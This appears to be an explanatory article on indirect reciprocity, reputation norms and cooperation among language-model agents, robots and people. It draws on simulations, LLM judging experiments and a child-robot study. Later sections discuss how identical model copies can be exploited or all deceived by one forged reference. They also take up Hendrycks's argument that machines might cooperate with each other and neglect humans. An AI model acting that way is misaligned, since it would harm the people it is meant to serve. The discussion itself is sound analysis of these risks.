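Three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of R, which is between 1 and 3, and the players share it equally. A player gets back only R/3 of the unit it contributes, so in a single round it always does better by contributing nothing. But if all three contribute, each gains R − 1.

Here, the other two players may both be good, both be bad, or be one of each, whereas a donor with one recipient faces only a good agent or a bad one. A norm that also considers the player's own standing has to cover 12 cases, and an action rule has to cover 6, which gives 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues checked all of them under public assessment, with each type of error occurring 2% of the time. At R = 2, they found 656 combinations in which agents contribute and no other action rule can spread. The number fell with the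 benefit, to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1.

Those last 128 norms also kept payoffs above 90% of the maximum. They share a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both of the other players are good, contributing earns a good reputation and withholding earns a bad one, whatever the player's own reputation. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good player withholds and stays good. These rules fix five of the 12 verdicts. Each of the other seven can be good or bad, which gives 2^7 = 128 norms. In encounters between two agents, the same principle produces the leading eight.

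To keep defection from spreading, players have to stop contributing even when only one member of their group is bad. Suppose a lone defector enters a population of contributors and R = 2. If its two partners contribute anyway, their 2 units become 4 and each of the three players gets 1.33. The defector keeps all of that, while a player in a group of three contributors gains only 1 after subtracting its contribution, so defection spreads. If the partners withhold once the defector has a bad reputation, it gets nothing. If players withheld only when a group had two bad members, they would respond too late, because a rare defector hardly ever meets another. For the same reason, how players judge actions in groups with two bad members has little effect on stability.

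The two good players would each have gained 0.33 if both had contributed, even with the defector in the group. They lose that gain by withholding because of the defector's reputation.

Twelve of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. If enough agents start in good standing, most of them stay there, but otherwise the population declines until almost everyone is bad and almost nobody contributes. These norms make it hard for a bad agent to regain good standing. Under the strictest, it has to contribute in a group where both other members are good. When 10% of the population is good, both other members are good in only about 1% of groups, whereas one partner in ten would be good if agents met in pairs.

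The tipping point appears only when observers wrongly condemn agents far more often than they wrongly approve of them. In the main example, observers wrongly condemned 5% of the time and wrongly approved 0.01% of the time. Wei and colleagues examined one norm more closely and found that its tipping point disappeared when false condemnations were no more than 20 times as common as false approvals. Mistaken approval makes defectors harder to spot, but it also allows a population with few good agents to recover.

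### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges

Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge all 12 cases, 50 times each. To avoid loaded words, they called the actions X and Y instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

With a basic prompt that explained only the game and the players' standing, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in nearly every case. This is close to image scoring, whereas many models in Pires and colleagues' study had already moved partway towards simple standing. Newer models evidently don't always apply a more complex norm, at least when the situation is unfamiliar.

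A second prompt added the main features of the leading eight, including that a good agent may refuse a bad recipient. A third prompt set the goal of sustaining contributions and deterring free riders, and said that withholding help can be an acceptable sanction. Both prompts made the models less likely to approve of helping bad players and more likely to approve of withholding help from them. The change was greatest when both of the other players were bad, which is the case where the verdict matters least for stability. When exactly one was bad, the models approved of withholding help in only a minority of cases.

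Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to judge free riders reliably, but the prompts may be partly responsible. The advice about the leading eight concerned a single recipient and didn't specify how to treat a mixed group. Wei and colleagues describe withholding only when everyone else is bad as the intuitive way to extend it. The third prompt also called for "fair treatment across participants", and withholding from a mixed group hurts a player who has done nothing wrong. A fourth prompt stating the group rule outright would have tested whether the models could apply it.

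### Inherited or worked out?

Pires and colleagues gave the models no norm, and neither did Wei and colleagues in their basic prompt, yet the models' answers followed recognizably human patterns. Theorists had described these norms long before the models existed, and researchers had looked for them in people. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested whether people use image scoring or standing. In an experiment described in *Reputation based cooperation*, people looked for information to help them tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

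People also seem to have trouble judging donors who face bad recipients, as the title of *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* suggests. A model that shared this attitude but could only answer "good" or "bad" might give each answer part of the time, which would look like a norm halfway between image scoring and simple standing. A closer comparison would give people and models the same stories and let both answer "neither". *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* describes 18 suitable scenarios for people, in which the donor and the recipient can each have a good reputation, a bad one or none.

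The models judged each case separately and never saw the consequences, so they couldn't learn a norm during the test and had to either recall one or reason one out. Resemblance to human norms doesn't settle which they did, because five of the leading eight's verdicts follow from the payoffs and a capable reasoner could reach them alone. But other results suggest that the models inherited human norms. Their verdicts changed with names and with the kind of help requested, neither of which affects the payoffs in the donation game. Models that had to maximize cooperation also moved towards a norm that sustains it poorly under public assessment.

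If the norms are inherited, giving a model the same stories before and after developers tune it would help show whether the norms come from the tuning or from the original training text. Removing all human norms from the training text would be much harder, because ordinary language is full of moral judgement. For example, Wei and colleagues used neutral labels for actions, but their prompt described action X as "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", which already sounds like praise.

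A cleaner test of whether agents worked out a norm or inherited it would have them label each other with two meaningless tags instead of "good" and "bad". A norm works equally well with its labels reversed (errors aside), so agents that learned one from payoffs alone should settle on each version about equally often. If language models always gave the same tag to helpers, they would probably be relying on a meaning they already had for it. Experimenters could also change the payoffs so that a familiar norm stopped working, and let agents play long enough to notice. A norm the agents had worked out should then change, while an inherited one might persist.

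A learner trained without human text cannot have picked up a norm from it, but it could still learn one from its neighbours. The neighbours of Lin and colleagues' program, for example, already followed simple standing or stern judging. Training a whole population of learners together without human text, a fixed norm or a penalty for disagreeing would be a fairer test of whether they can discover a norm themselves.

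Agents may act alike out of imitation or calculation, so observing their behaviour is not enough to detect a new norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) therefore asked agents privately, after each round of a group game, what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. Each run had 12 agents using one of four small language models, and contributions could range from 0 to 10. Asking the questions raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39, depending on the model.

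The agents largely agreed from early on about what counted as an acceptable contribution. In the first three rounds, their views typically differed by only about one unit (the standard deviation), even though the prompts had given them different tendencies to cooperate. Their answers became more alike over 20 rounds, which Muralidharan and colleagues describe as the development of shared expectations. The agents may have reached their early agreement by learning from each other very quickly, or they may have started with similar views because they were copies of one model. Mixing models that begin with different norms would help to distinguish these explanations. If such a population settled on a norm that none of its members had applied at the start, training text alone would be a much less convincing explanation.

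## Are populations of identical agents fragile or easy to exploit?

Copies of one model, like the agents in Muralidharan and colleagues' experiment, may agree from the start on what is acceptable. This agreement makes reputations easier to use, but it could also mean that an exploiter who succeeds against one agent succeeds against all of them.

Agents can be identical in their genome or model weights, in their strategy, or in their assessment rule, and any of these can vary while the others stay the same. In Vallinder and Hughes's study, all the agents in a population ran on the same model but wrote different strategies. Two discriminators from different developers have different weights but the same strategy. In a population where every agent uses stern judging as its assessment rule, some may still help everybody, whatever they think of the recipient.

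### How discriminators lose ground

If everyone helps and nobody makes mistakes, all agents stay in good standing. Discriminators then never refuse to help, so they behave like unconditional helpers. In a round where each agent is donor once and recipient once, both types earn b − c, or 4 with b = 5 and c = 1. Selection favours neither type, and their shares of the population drift at random.

The difference matters once a defector appears. Let z be the share of discriminators and q the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. The defector meets a refusal with probability qz, so it earns b(1 − qz). That is more than b − c when

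z < c/(qb).

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 1/2.5, or 40%:

| Share of discriminators | Defector's payoff per round | Everyone else's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0% | 5 | 4 |

These figures are for a defector that already has a record. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) also counts the defector's first round, when nobody knows anything about it. If w is the probability of another round, the threshold becomes c/(wqb). For agents that play five rounds on average, w is 0.8 and discriminators must make up at least 50% of the population.

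Drift can fairly easily push the share of discriminators down to such a threshold. Suppose they start at 90% and the threshold is 40%. Drift leaves the expected share unchanged, so if p is the chance that discriminators fall to 40% before the unconditional helpers die out, then 0.4p + (1 − p) = 0.9, and p is one in six. If discriminators start at 70%, p is one in two. Large populations take longer to reach the threshold because random changes in their shares are smaller.

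When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their image-scoring simulations, so that one offspring in a thousand got a random strategy, the populations went through endless cycles. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replaced discriminators, and defectors then returned. Cooperation lasted much longer when they left unconditional helpers out of the simulation.

Checking records may also reduce an agent's payoff, and then unconditional helpers have an actual advantage. Brandt and Sigmund discuss a model of direct reciprocity by Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak that similarly subtracts a small amount from the payoff of tit for tat, a strategy that starts by helping and then copies the partner's last move. In the version for an infinite population without mutation, defectors win from almost any starting mixture. But a finite population spends most of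 its time with nearly all agents playing tit for tat if it is large enough, partners meet for enough rounds and mutations are rare.

Programs that never copy one another don't drift, but their developers can produce the same outcome. If checking recipients' records hasn't changed any decisions in a year, an engineer may well remove the check to save computing time.

### Accidents and attacks

Errors give discriminators reason to refuse help, but whether this benefits them depends on the norm. Under image scoring it hurts them, because even justified refusals count against them. If 5% of donations fail in a population with 60% discriminators and 40% unconditional helpers, the unconditional helpers earn about 0.014 more per round by Brandt and Sigmund's formulas. The discriminators' share therefore falls steadily instead of drifting randomly, until it reaches about 42%, the new threshold below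 which defectors can invade.

Under the leading eight norms, errors protect discriminators against unconditional helpers. In *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, Albert and Rusch (2013) point out that an unconditional helper acts differently from a discriminator only when it meets a recipient in bad standing, and without errors there are none. Suppose that errors keep 2% of agents in bad standing, nearly everyone is a discriminator and all records are public. An unconditional helper then wastes an average of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 per round on recipients that a discriminator would refuse. Under stern judging, it also falls into bad standing each time and misses the next benefit, losing a further 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 per round on average.

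A population of discriminators can resist unconditional helpers even if the norm doesn't condemn helping bad recipients. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) studies a rule under which a donor keeps its existing reputation whenever the recipient is bad. Unconditional helpers gain nothing from helping bad recipients under this rule, and they typically do worse than discriminators. A population of discriminators is therefore stable as long as errors are small.

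Defectors themselves can have a similar effect. In Nowak and Sigmund's two-round game, discriminators help everyone in the first round and know all the records in the second. With b = 5 and c = 1, their equations give these outcomes when a few defectors enter a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers:

| Discriminators when defectors arrive | What the defectors do | Discriminators afterwards |
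|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Die out at once | About the same |
| 35% | Spread, then die out | 47% |
| 30% | Spread, then die out | 60% |
| 26% | Spread, then die out | 87% |
| Below 25% | Take over | None |

When discriminators make up between 25% and 40% of the population, defectors thrive at first by exploiting unconditional helpers. As these helpers become rarer, defectors increasingly meet discriminators, which refuse to help them. The invasion fails and leaves more discriminators than before. Nowak and Sigmund conclude that cooperation is safer when defectors attack often, since drift then has little time to push the discriminators' share below 25%.

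This protection depends on the fixed number of rounds, however. Discriminators gain on unconditional helpers because they save c by refusing defectors in round two, and there is no third round in which others could refuse them help because of their bad scores. When the game ends at an unpredictable time, Brandt and Sigmund find no middle range. Defectors either die out or take over, and while they are dying out, unconditional helpers earn more than discriminators. Regular attacks then don't restore the discriminators and may even reduce their share slightly.

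A designer who wanted to keep a population alert to defectors could release a few test defectors. This would probably backfire under image scoring in any open-ended game. But if the norm excuses justified refusals, test defectors making up 2% of the population should handicap unconditional helpers about as much as the accidents in the example above.

### Strategies that are missing

A uniform population can look stable only because nobody has introduced the strategy that would beat it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that learning agents under image scoring can sustain discrimination exactly when γq is greater than c/b, where γ is the weight they put on the next round's payoff. With γ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and c/b = 0.2, the condition is easily met, since γq is 0.45. But these agents always refuse bad recipients and learn only whether to help good ones. None can become an unconditional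 helper, so the drift that undermined Nowak and Sigmund's populations cannot start.

Albert and Rusch make the same criticism of the leading eight. The proofs of stability cover only strategies that depend solely on the two agents' reputations, so they leave out opportunists that help until they can safely stop. In Albert and Rusch's example, each agent plays two games in its life, with different partners, and both partners decide at the same time. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators earn 4 in each game, 8 in total. An opportunist that helps in the first game and refuses in the second earns 4 + 5 = 9. Once every agent does this, each earns only 4, and a newcomer that refuses in both games earns 5. Once all agents refuse in both games, they all earn 0.

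Albert and Rusch show that cooperation can break down even when agents don't know which game is their last, as real agents may not. Occasional encounters that are unusually tempting or private are enough to cause this. The first opportunists to exploit such encounters can create further opportunities for others.

One solution is to let each newcomer inherit its parent's reputation. An opportunist can still exploit another agent in its last game, but its offspring start with a bad reputation and get no help from discriminators. This works because offspring behave like their parents, so a parent's record predicts what its offspring will do.

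Inherited reputation suits software copies because they closely resemble their source. If one copy of an agent has cheated, an observer has good reason to distrust the others. But this holds only for copies that share both weights and instructions. If a model runs under thousands of different customers' prompts, honest copies would lose their reputations because of a few dishonest ones. A cheating agent could also avoid inheriting a bad reputation by hiding which model it runs on.

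### Copies are not relatives

Kin selection might seem to protect a population of copies, since each of them helps agents with exactly the same genome. It doesn't, because relatedness compares the agents that meet with the population as a whole. If Q is the chance that two interacting agents are copies and Q̄ is the same chance for two agents drawn at random, then

r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄).

When agents mix freely, Q and Q̄ are practically equal and r is about zero, even if 99% of the agents are identical.

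Among 99 copies of a program that helps everyone, a single defector earns 5 and each helper earns about 3.95. The defector's program will therefore spread, and the near-perfect similarity of the other agents doesn't prevent this.

Grouping changes this. Suppose that agents spend a share r of their meetings with copies of themselves and the rest with agents drawn at random. A helper's chance of meeting another helper is then higher than a defector's by exactly r, whatever the mix in the population. The helper therefore receives an extra rb on average, so helpers do better when rb > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, r must be greater than 1/5. Waibel's cloned groups met this condition in many of the experiments because robots that kept their food were grouped with others that did the same.

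Relatedness can only be measured on a trait that varies. All agents in Vallinder and Hughes's populations had the same weights, so Q and Q̄ were both 1 for weights, and the relatedness formula gives 0/0. Relatedness would have to be measured on their written strategies instead, and the pairings did not favour agents with similar strategies.

Companies that run many copies of one model could face the same problem. Someone who gets access to the model can tell a copy to accept help and never give any. Because this copy has the same weights as the copies it exploits, a weight check would wrongly identify it as one of them. Grouping agents by who controls their instructions would protect them better than grouping them by model.

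### One flaw in every copy

Drift and mutation are slow compared with a deliberate attack. Suppose that any given forged reference has a 10% chance of deceiving an agent, and an attacker finds one that works on its first victim. If the agents' weaknesses are independent, the same reference will deceive about 10% of the rest, so with 100 further donors and b = 5 the attacker collects about 50 units. If the agents are identical copies that respond in the same way every time, the reference will deceive all of them and the attacker collects 500 units.

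Identical agents are also bad at catching one another's mistakes. If five independent judges each misread a case 10% of the time, a majority of them gets it wrong in only 0.9% of cases, compared with 10% for five copies that always make the same mistakes. An agent wrongly judged to be bad can't get help by looking for another donor, since the next copy will judge it the same way.

Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how alike they are by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group had to match an unseen partner, and a third had to give a different answer from the partner's. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times in each condition, without any memory of its other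 answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues call agreement without any incentive primary monoculture, and they call it strategic monoculture when agents raise or lower their agreement because it matters. The models both raised and lowered theirs. For example, they named the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any positive number would do, but in 78.8% when they had to match a partner.

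The models were much worse than people at avoiding matching answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when it was supposed to give a different one. DeepSeek-R1 did best, matching its copy 11% of the time, and reasoning models generally did better than others. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but copies that reason alike tend to pick the same obscure thing.

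The models could produce other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered agreement too little to be statistically significant. Giving the models descriptions of different people to play for made them somewhat more like the human participants, but they were still much worse at avoiding a match. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference on average, though it helped models without step-by-step reasoning avoid a match.

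Naming flowers is a different task from judging reputations, so these percentages don't measure how often the same trick would deceive two models. Ballestero and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models' answers are highly correlated even when they are wrong. They also cite evidence from cryptocurrency markets, where access to generative AI appears to have made traders behave more alike.

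The evidence is thinner for populations that depend on reputation. Most of Zhu and colleagues' single-model populations coped with two colluding liars, but the liars followed a simple plan. Nobody searched, as a serious attacker would, for the message most likely to fool that particular model. The models in Pires and colleagues' study changed their verdicts slightly when only the names changed. In a population of copies, an agent with a disfavored name could face the same bias from every donor it meets.

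Identical agents can also fail by all helping the same recipient. Suppose ten donors each choose one of ten equally needy recipients without consulting the others. If they all reason identically and choose the same recipient, the other nine get nothing. If they choose at random, about 6.5 recipients get help on average. In this case the agents need to vary whom they help, even though they all follow the same generous strategy.

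### Helping one's own kind

Similarity can be an advantage. Agents with the same rule and the same records avoid the disagreements that destroyed cooperation under private assessment. Copies of a model also find a common answer far more often than people do, which should help them settle on conventions without discussion, though 72% agreement is not enough for every task. Zhu and colleagues' agents were also copies, but their cooperation fell sharply when they had to report on each other with unexplained ones and zeros.

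Exact copies may have a further reason to help each other. Suppose two of them play the donation game simultaneously, and each expects the other to make the same choice with probability a. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's expects ab − c from helping and (1 − a)b from refusing. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping looks better if a is above 60%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to help, since an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's. The reasoning fails against a defector that falsely claims to be a copy.

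In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a model in which agents decide whether to help based only on similarity, without memory or reputation. Each agent has a tag, a visible number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent helps a partner if their tags differ by no more than the agent's tolerance. An agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 will help one with a tag of 0.51 but not one with a tag of 0.60. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit both numbers with occasional mutations. With 100 agents, three chances each to give per generation, and each donation giving the recipient ten times what the donor lost, about 74% of encounters ended in a donation.

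The agents formed temporary clusters that shared a tag. Tolerance within a cluster tended to drift upwards. A mutant with a slightly different tag and a low tolerance could then get help from the cluster without returning it, and its descendants took over. But they shared its tag, so they helped each other and became the next cluster.

Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the model forced these agents to help any partner with an identical tag, because tolerance could not fall below zero and the difference between identical tags is zero. Offspring usually inherited their parent's tag unchanged, which guaranteed a supply of such partners. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse partners with the same tag, cooperation collapsed.

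The objection is strong. Without the forced donations, the tag is another green beard, and a mutant can carry it without helping anyone. The rest of the model resembles kin selection, because agents with identical tags are mostly close descendants of one ancestor. Tags could still be useful to machines if cheats could not copy them, for instance if secure hardware certified which program an agent was running. The certificate would have to cover the agent's instructions too, or a copy with selfish instructions would carry a genuine tag.

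Helping one's own kind also means refusing to help others. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) combined groups of this sort with indirect reciprocity. Their agents decided whether to donate based on the recipient's reputation and their own strategy, which included a level of prejudice against outsiders, and they copied agents that had recently earned more. Cooperation and prejudice rose together, with most of the help staying inside groups. The agents were simple strategies in a simulation, although press coverage presented the result as a warning about prejudiced robots. Prejudice could spread among them without any hostility towards outsiders, because they only had to copy whoever was doing well.

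In those simulations, prejudice spread less easily when the population contained more distinct subpopulations, and when agents dealt with outsiders and learnt from them. Unprejudiced groups could then cooperate with one another instead of being an isolated minority. This would be harder with only two large groups, such as the agents of two dominant developers.

### Where variety helps

A mixture of strategies can support cooperation, at least for a time. *Ignorance Is Bliss, But for Whom?* (2016) simulated image scoring among agents in networks of different densities and replaced a fifth of the initial discriminators with unconditional helpers. Across 162 combinations of conditions, this significantly reduced the final share of defectors in 69, increased it in 13 and made no clear difference in the other 80. On average there were about 8% fewer defectors. Under image scoring, discriminators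 lose their good standing when they refuse to help a defector. Unconditional helpers probably made up for this weakness by continuing to help those discriminators.

The harm occurred mostly where cooperation was already difficult, such as when the benefit was only twice the cost and each agent had ten neighbours. The main simulations also had no mutation, so defectors that died out could not return after drift had made unconditional helpers common, which is when Nowak and Sigmund's populations collapsed. A few unconditional helpers are therefore a reasonable remedy for image scoring only if something keeps their number down. Discriminators don't need this remedy under a norm that excuses justified refusals.

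Variety in the assessment rule is much more dangerous. Suppose three of five judges use simple standing and two use image scoring. The majority will excuse a donor that refuses to help a known defector. If another image scorer replaces one of the three, the majority will condemn the donor, even though no judge has misread anything. Adding judges doesn't fix this, because the disagreement isn't a random error that averages out.

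It therefore makes sense for agents to share one published rule but have different models establish the facts it applies to, such as whether a donor really helped and whether a reference is genuine. A trick that deceives one developer's model would then have to deceive the others as well. Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that this would help only somewhat. In the task where any valid answer would do, two different models still agreed more than twice as often as two people did.

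## What happens when people are part of the population?

In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) simulate both the people and the machines in a mixed population of 100 agents. Most of the agents represent people because they adapt, usually by copying others that earn more. The rest are artificial agents with a fixed strategy. They all play the donation game with public reputations, and three kinds of error each occur 1% of the time.

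### Five machines in a hundred

Pires and Santos concentrate on a hard case, with b = 2 and c = 1, in which nearly all the adapting agents defect if there are no machines. Under simple standing and stern judging, about five artificial discriminators in the population of 100 were enough to get almost everyone to cooperate. When b was only 1.1, it took about 15.

These numbers are surprisingly low. With public records, discriminators earn more than defectors only if they make up more than c/b of the population, which is half when b = 2. Below that share, people who discriminate should tend to stop.

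The machines can't give up discrimination, however. Suppose five people and five machines discriminate and everyone else defects. A defector can copy any of the ten, but only the five people can switch to defection. Even if each of them is 1.5 times as likely to switch as a defector making the opposite comparison, ten people take up discrimination for every 7.5 who drop it. Discrimination can therefore spread even while discriminators earn less than defectors. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying the machines, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern. Artificial discriminators also change what people earn, because they help those in good standing and refuse the rest.

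People may not judge machines by the same standard as one another, so Pires and Santos also tried artificial discriminators with a permanently good or bad reputation:

| Norm | Machines earn their reputation | Machines always count as good | Machines always count as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing, stern judging | Cooperation rises sharply | Cooperation rises sharply | Rises with a few machines, falls with more |
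| Image scoring | Rises, then slips slightly as machines are added | Rises further | Rises with a few machines, falls with more |
| Shunning | Little effect | Cooperation rises sharply | No reported gain |

Machines with a permanently bad reputation refuse to help one another, which is why large numbers of them do harm. A permanently good reputation works best in the model, but Pires and Santos warn against treating this as a reason to trust AI uncritically. The benefit depends on the machines continuing to discriminate. An owner could reprogram machines with a permanently good reputation to defect, and they would still receive help.

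Machines that help everyone hardly changed the adapting agents' behaviour, because they give to helpers and defectors alike, so nobody gains by becoming a helper. By contrast, a small share of artificial defectors destroyed cooperation under every norm, even when recipients gained far more from help than helpers gave up. Artificial defectors are also easier to build than discriminators, since a program that always refuses needs no access to anyone's record.

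### A machine that observers can agree about

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, removed the public record. Each person has a private opinion of everyone else, so a refusal that one observer considers justified may look selfish to another. Without machines, cooperation in this model stays close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning. It is higher under image scoring, but still below 65% when b is three times c.

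The new population includes a single artificial agent, which could be one central chatbot or many robots that share a database. A person meets it in a fixed share of encounters, called τ. People can't copy it, and they judge it only by whether it helps. Pires and Santos base this last assumption on research suggesting that people judge machines by their actions and other people by their intentions.

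An artificial discriminator raised cooperation under all four norms. A small amount of contact (τ) was enough under image scoring and simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, more contact was needed before cooperation jumped from almost none to nearly universal.

The machine has two advantages. The first is that it treats itself as a recipient in good standing, so it can learn a lot from how people treat it. Suppose that everyone defects under simple standing and nobody makes errors. A defector earns a bad name by refusing a good recipient and a good name by refusing a bad one, so without the machine about half of all defectors look good to any observer. The machine counts every refusal it receives as bad, so if it is involved in half of all encounters, it considers only a third of defectors good. Someone who helps everybody always looks good to it. With b = 5 and c = 1, a lone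 helper among defectors gets 2.5 per round from the machine and gives up 1, which leaves 1.5, while a defector gets 0.83.

The other advantage is that people can agree about the machine even when they disagree about one another. They judge it by image scoring, so their opinion of it doesn't depend on what they think of the people it helps or refuses to help. Once the machine has a good reputation, all observers agree that helping it is good and refusing to help it is bad. When Pires and Santos had people judge the machine by stern judging as well, the machine no longer reduced disagreement, although cooperation still rose.

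More cooperation doesn't always come with less disagreement, though. Under shunning, people at first agree that almost everyone is bad, and the machine increases disagreement because some people gain a good reputation with some observers.

As people deal with the machine more often, most people in the model end up helping unconditionally and leave the machine to refuse defectors. Pires and Santos describe this as delegation. It makes the population dependent on one system. If its operator switched it off, few people would still refuse defectors, and earlier models suggest that defectors would then spread. A mistake in the machine's records would also affect everyone it deals with. Pires and Santos say they don't endorse algorithmic discrimination, and they mention the ethical problem of letting machines decide what counts as acceptable behaviour.

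### Children, a robot and LEGO bricks

Neither model shows how real people treat a machine with a reputation. In *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires (2025) acknowledges the gap between theory and experiment and plans user studies to find out which norms people apply in mixed groups. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 131 children aged 8 to 10 at one public school in Western Europe.

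Each child played a game with a small wheeled robot called Dash. Both players had three LEGO bricks and could either play them all or keep them all. These are the numbers of bricks the child ended up with:

| | Robot plays | Robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Child plays | 5 | 0 |
| Child keeps | 3 | 3 |

Before playing, the child watched the robot play the same game with another child, whom the researchers had told to play all three bricks. In half the sessions the robot announced that it would play and pushed its bricks forward. In the other half it announced that it wouldn't and stayed still, and the other child lost everything. The watching child then took a turn with the robot, which always played this time. Afterwards the child added the bricks to a tower the children were building together and became the partner for the next participant. Neto and colleagues excluded 15 children who had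 refused to play their bricks as instructed when they were the partner, which left 58 in each condition.

Of the children who had seen the robot play, 81% played with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep its bricks. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the children used what they had seen the robot do to somebody else.

It is less clear that the children were rewarding the robot. A donor in the donation game always gives something up by helping, but in this game a child who plays gains two bricks if the robot plays too. On average, playing leaves the child with more bricks than not playing whenever the chance that the robot will play is above 60%. A child who has just watched the robot keep its bricks has good reason to expect it to do so again, so a child who wanted only to collect bricks could have behaved as most of these children did. Neto and colleagues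 recognise that trust plays a role in the game and suggest using other games to separate it from reciprocity. A donation game would do this, because a child who gave bricks to a generous robot would get nothing back.

A researcher outside the room operated the robot by remote control, so the robot itself learnt nothing. To see whether a robot could learn to cooperate from such children, Neto and colleagues simulated one over 2,000 rounds, each with a new child who had seen only its previous move. The simulated children played 81% of the time after seeing the robot play and 36% after seeing it keep its bricks.

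A robot that always plays gets an average of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 bricks, which is better than the 3 it gets by keeping. But if a robot that has been keeping its bricks plays once, it meets a child who saw it keep them and gets only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 on average, so playing looks worse than keeping. It has to play at least twice in a row to find out what a good reputation is worth. Q-learners in the donation game have a similar problem with delayed rewards.

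Two of the three standard learning methods did well. One, which usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random, played 95% of the time. Another, which gives extra weight to actions it has tried less often, played 93% of the time. The third, Thompson sampling, draws a guess about each action's value from its current beliefs and takes the action with the higher guess. It played only about 60% of the time. The comparison favours the first two because Neto and colleagues had tuned them to cooperate as much as possible in this game.

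The children's leniency may matter as well. When Neto and colleagues varied the percentages, the second method could fail if almost no child played with a robot that had kept its bricks. Strict discriminators punish a defecting learner, but they also prevent it from discovering that cooperation is rewarded. The first method hardly depended on leniency, as long as at least 60% of children played with a robot they had seen play.

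These simulated children never change, but real children might become less curious about the robot or learn to exploit it. The experiment measured only one choice, made immediately after the demonstration.

Adults may care little whether a group member is a machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed to a common pot in groups that included a bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. Under both descriptions, average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 over ten rounds. They were also similar whether the bot always cooperated, cooperated conditionally or contributed nothing. But participants received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so the bot couldn't earn a reputation of its own.

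### Would reciprocity among machines include people?

In all of these studies, people have something to offer a machine. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this may not last, and that the mechanisms behind altruism could then lead machines to help one another and neglect us.

The difficulty is clearest in direct reciprocity. If machines become so capable that a person's help is worth only 0.5 to them, a machine that gives up 1 to help a person loses 0.5 overall, even if the person is certain to help in return.

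Kin selection is no better for people. Copies of a program can be related to each other, but they share no genome with people, so any favouritism towards relatives would exclude us. Selection between groups would favour machines that cooperate within their group, and would favour groups that include people only if people make those groups more successful.

Indirect reciprocity gives machines more reason to help people than direct reciprocity does, because other machines can repay the help even if the person is entirely helpless. This depends on whether the machines' norm treats refusing to help a person as wrong.

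The payoffs don't guarantee a norm that protects people. Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1, and that in one encounter in five the recipient is a person who can give nothing back. Machines that help both people and machines receive an average of 4 per round and give up 1, which leaves 3. Machines that help only machines also receive 4 but give up 0.8, which leaves 3.2. In a population whose norm protects people, a single machine that refused to help them would lose its good reputation. But a population whose norm had never protected people would do slightly better, and that norm could spread if machines or their developers copied whatever was most profitable. People would be safer as observers, because a machine whose earnings depend on customers' opinions has a reason to treat them well even when they can't do it any favours.

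Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, disputes a different step in Hendrycks's argument, the claim that competition between companies and between armed forces exposes AI systems to natural selection and so makes them selfish. Boudry accepts that AI systems meet the usual minimum conditions for natural selection. But dogs meet them too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive ones reproduce. Boudry argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that AI systems remain domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop and release. He and Simon Friederich discuss the question at greater length in an academic paper.

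Boudry thinks competition needn't change this, because companies compete to give customers what they want. Aviation is fiercely competitive and has become much safer, since passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Even hostile governments have no use for a weapon that turns on its makers. But Boudry concedes that Hendrycks is right that superintelligent machines could become dangerous if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment.

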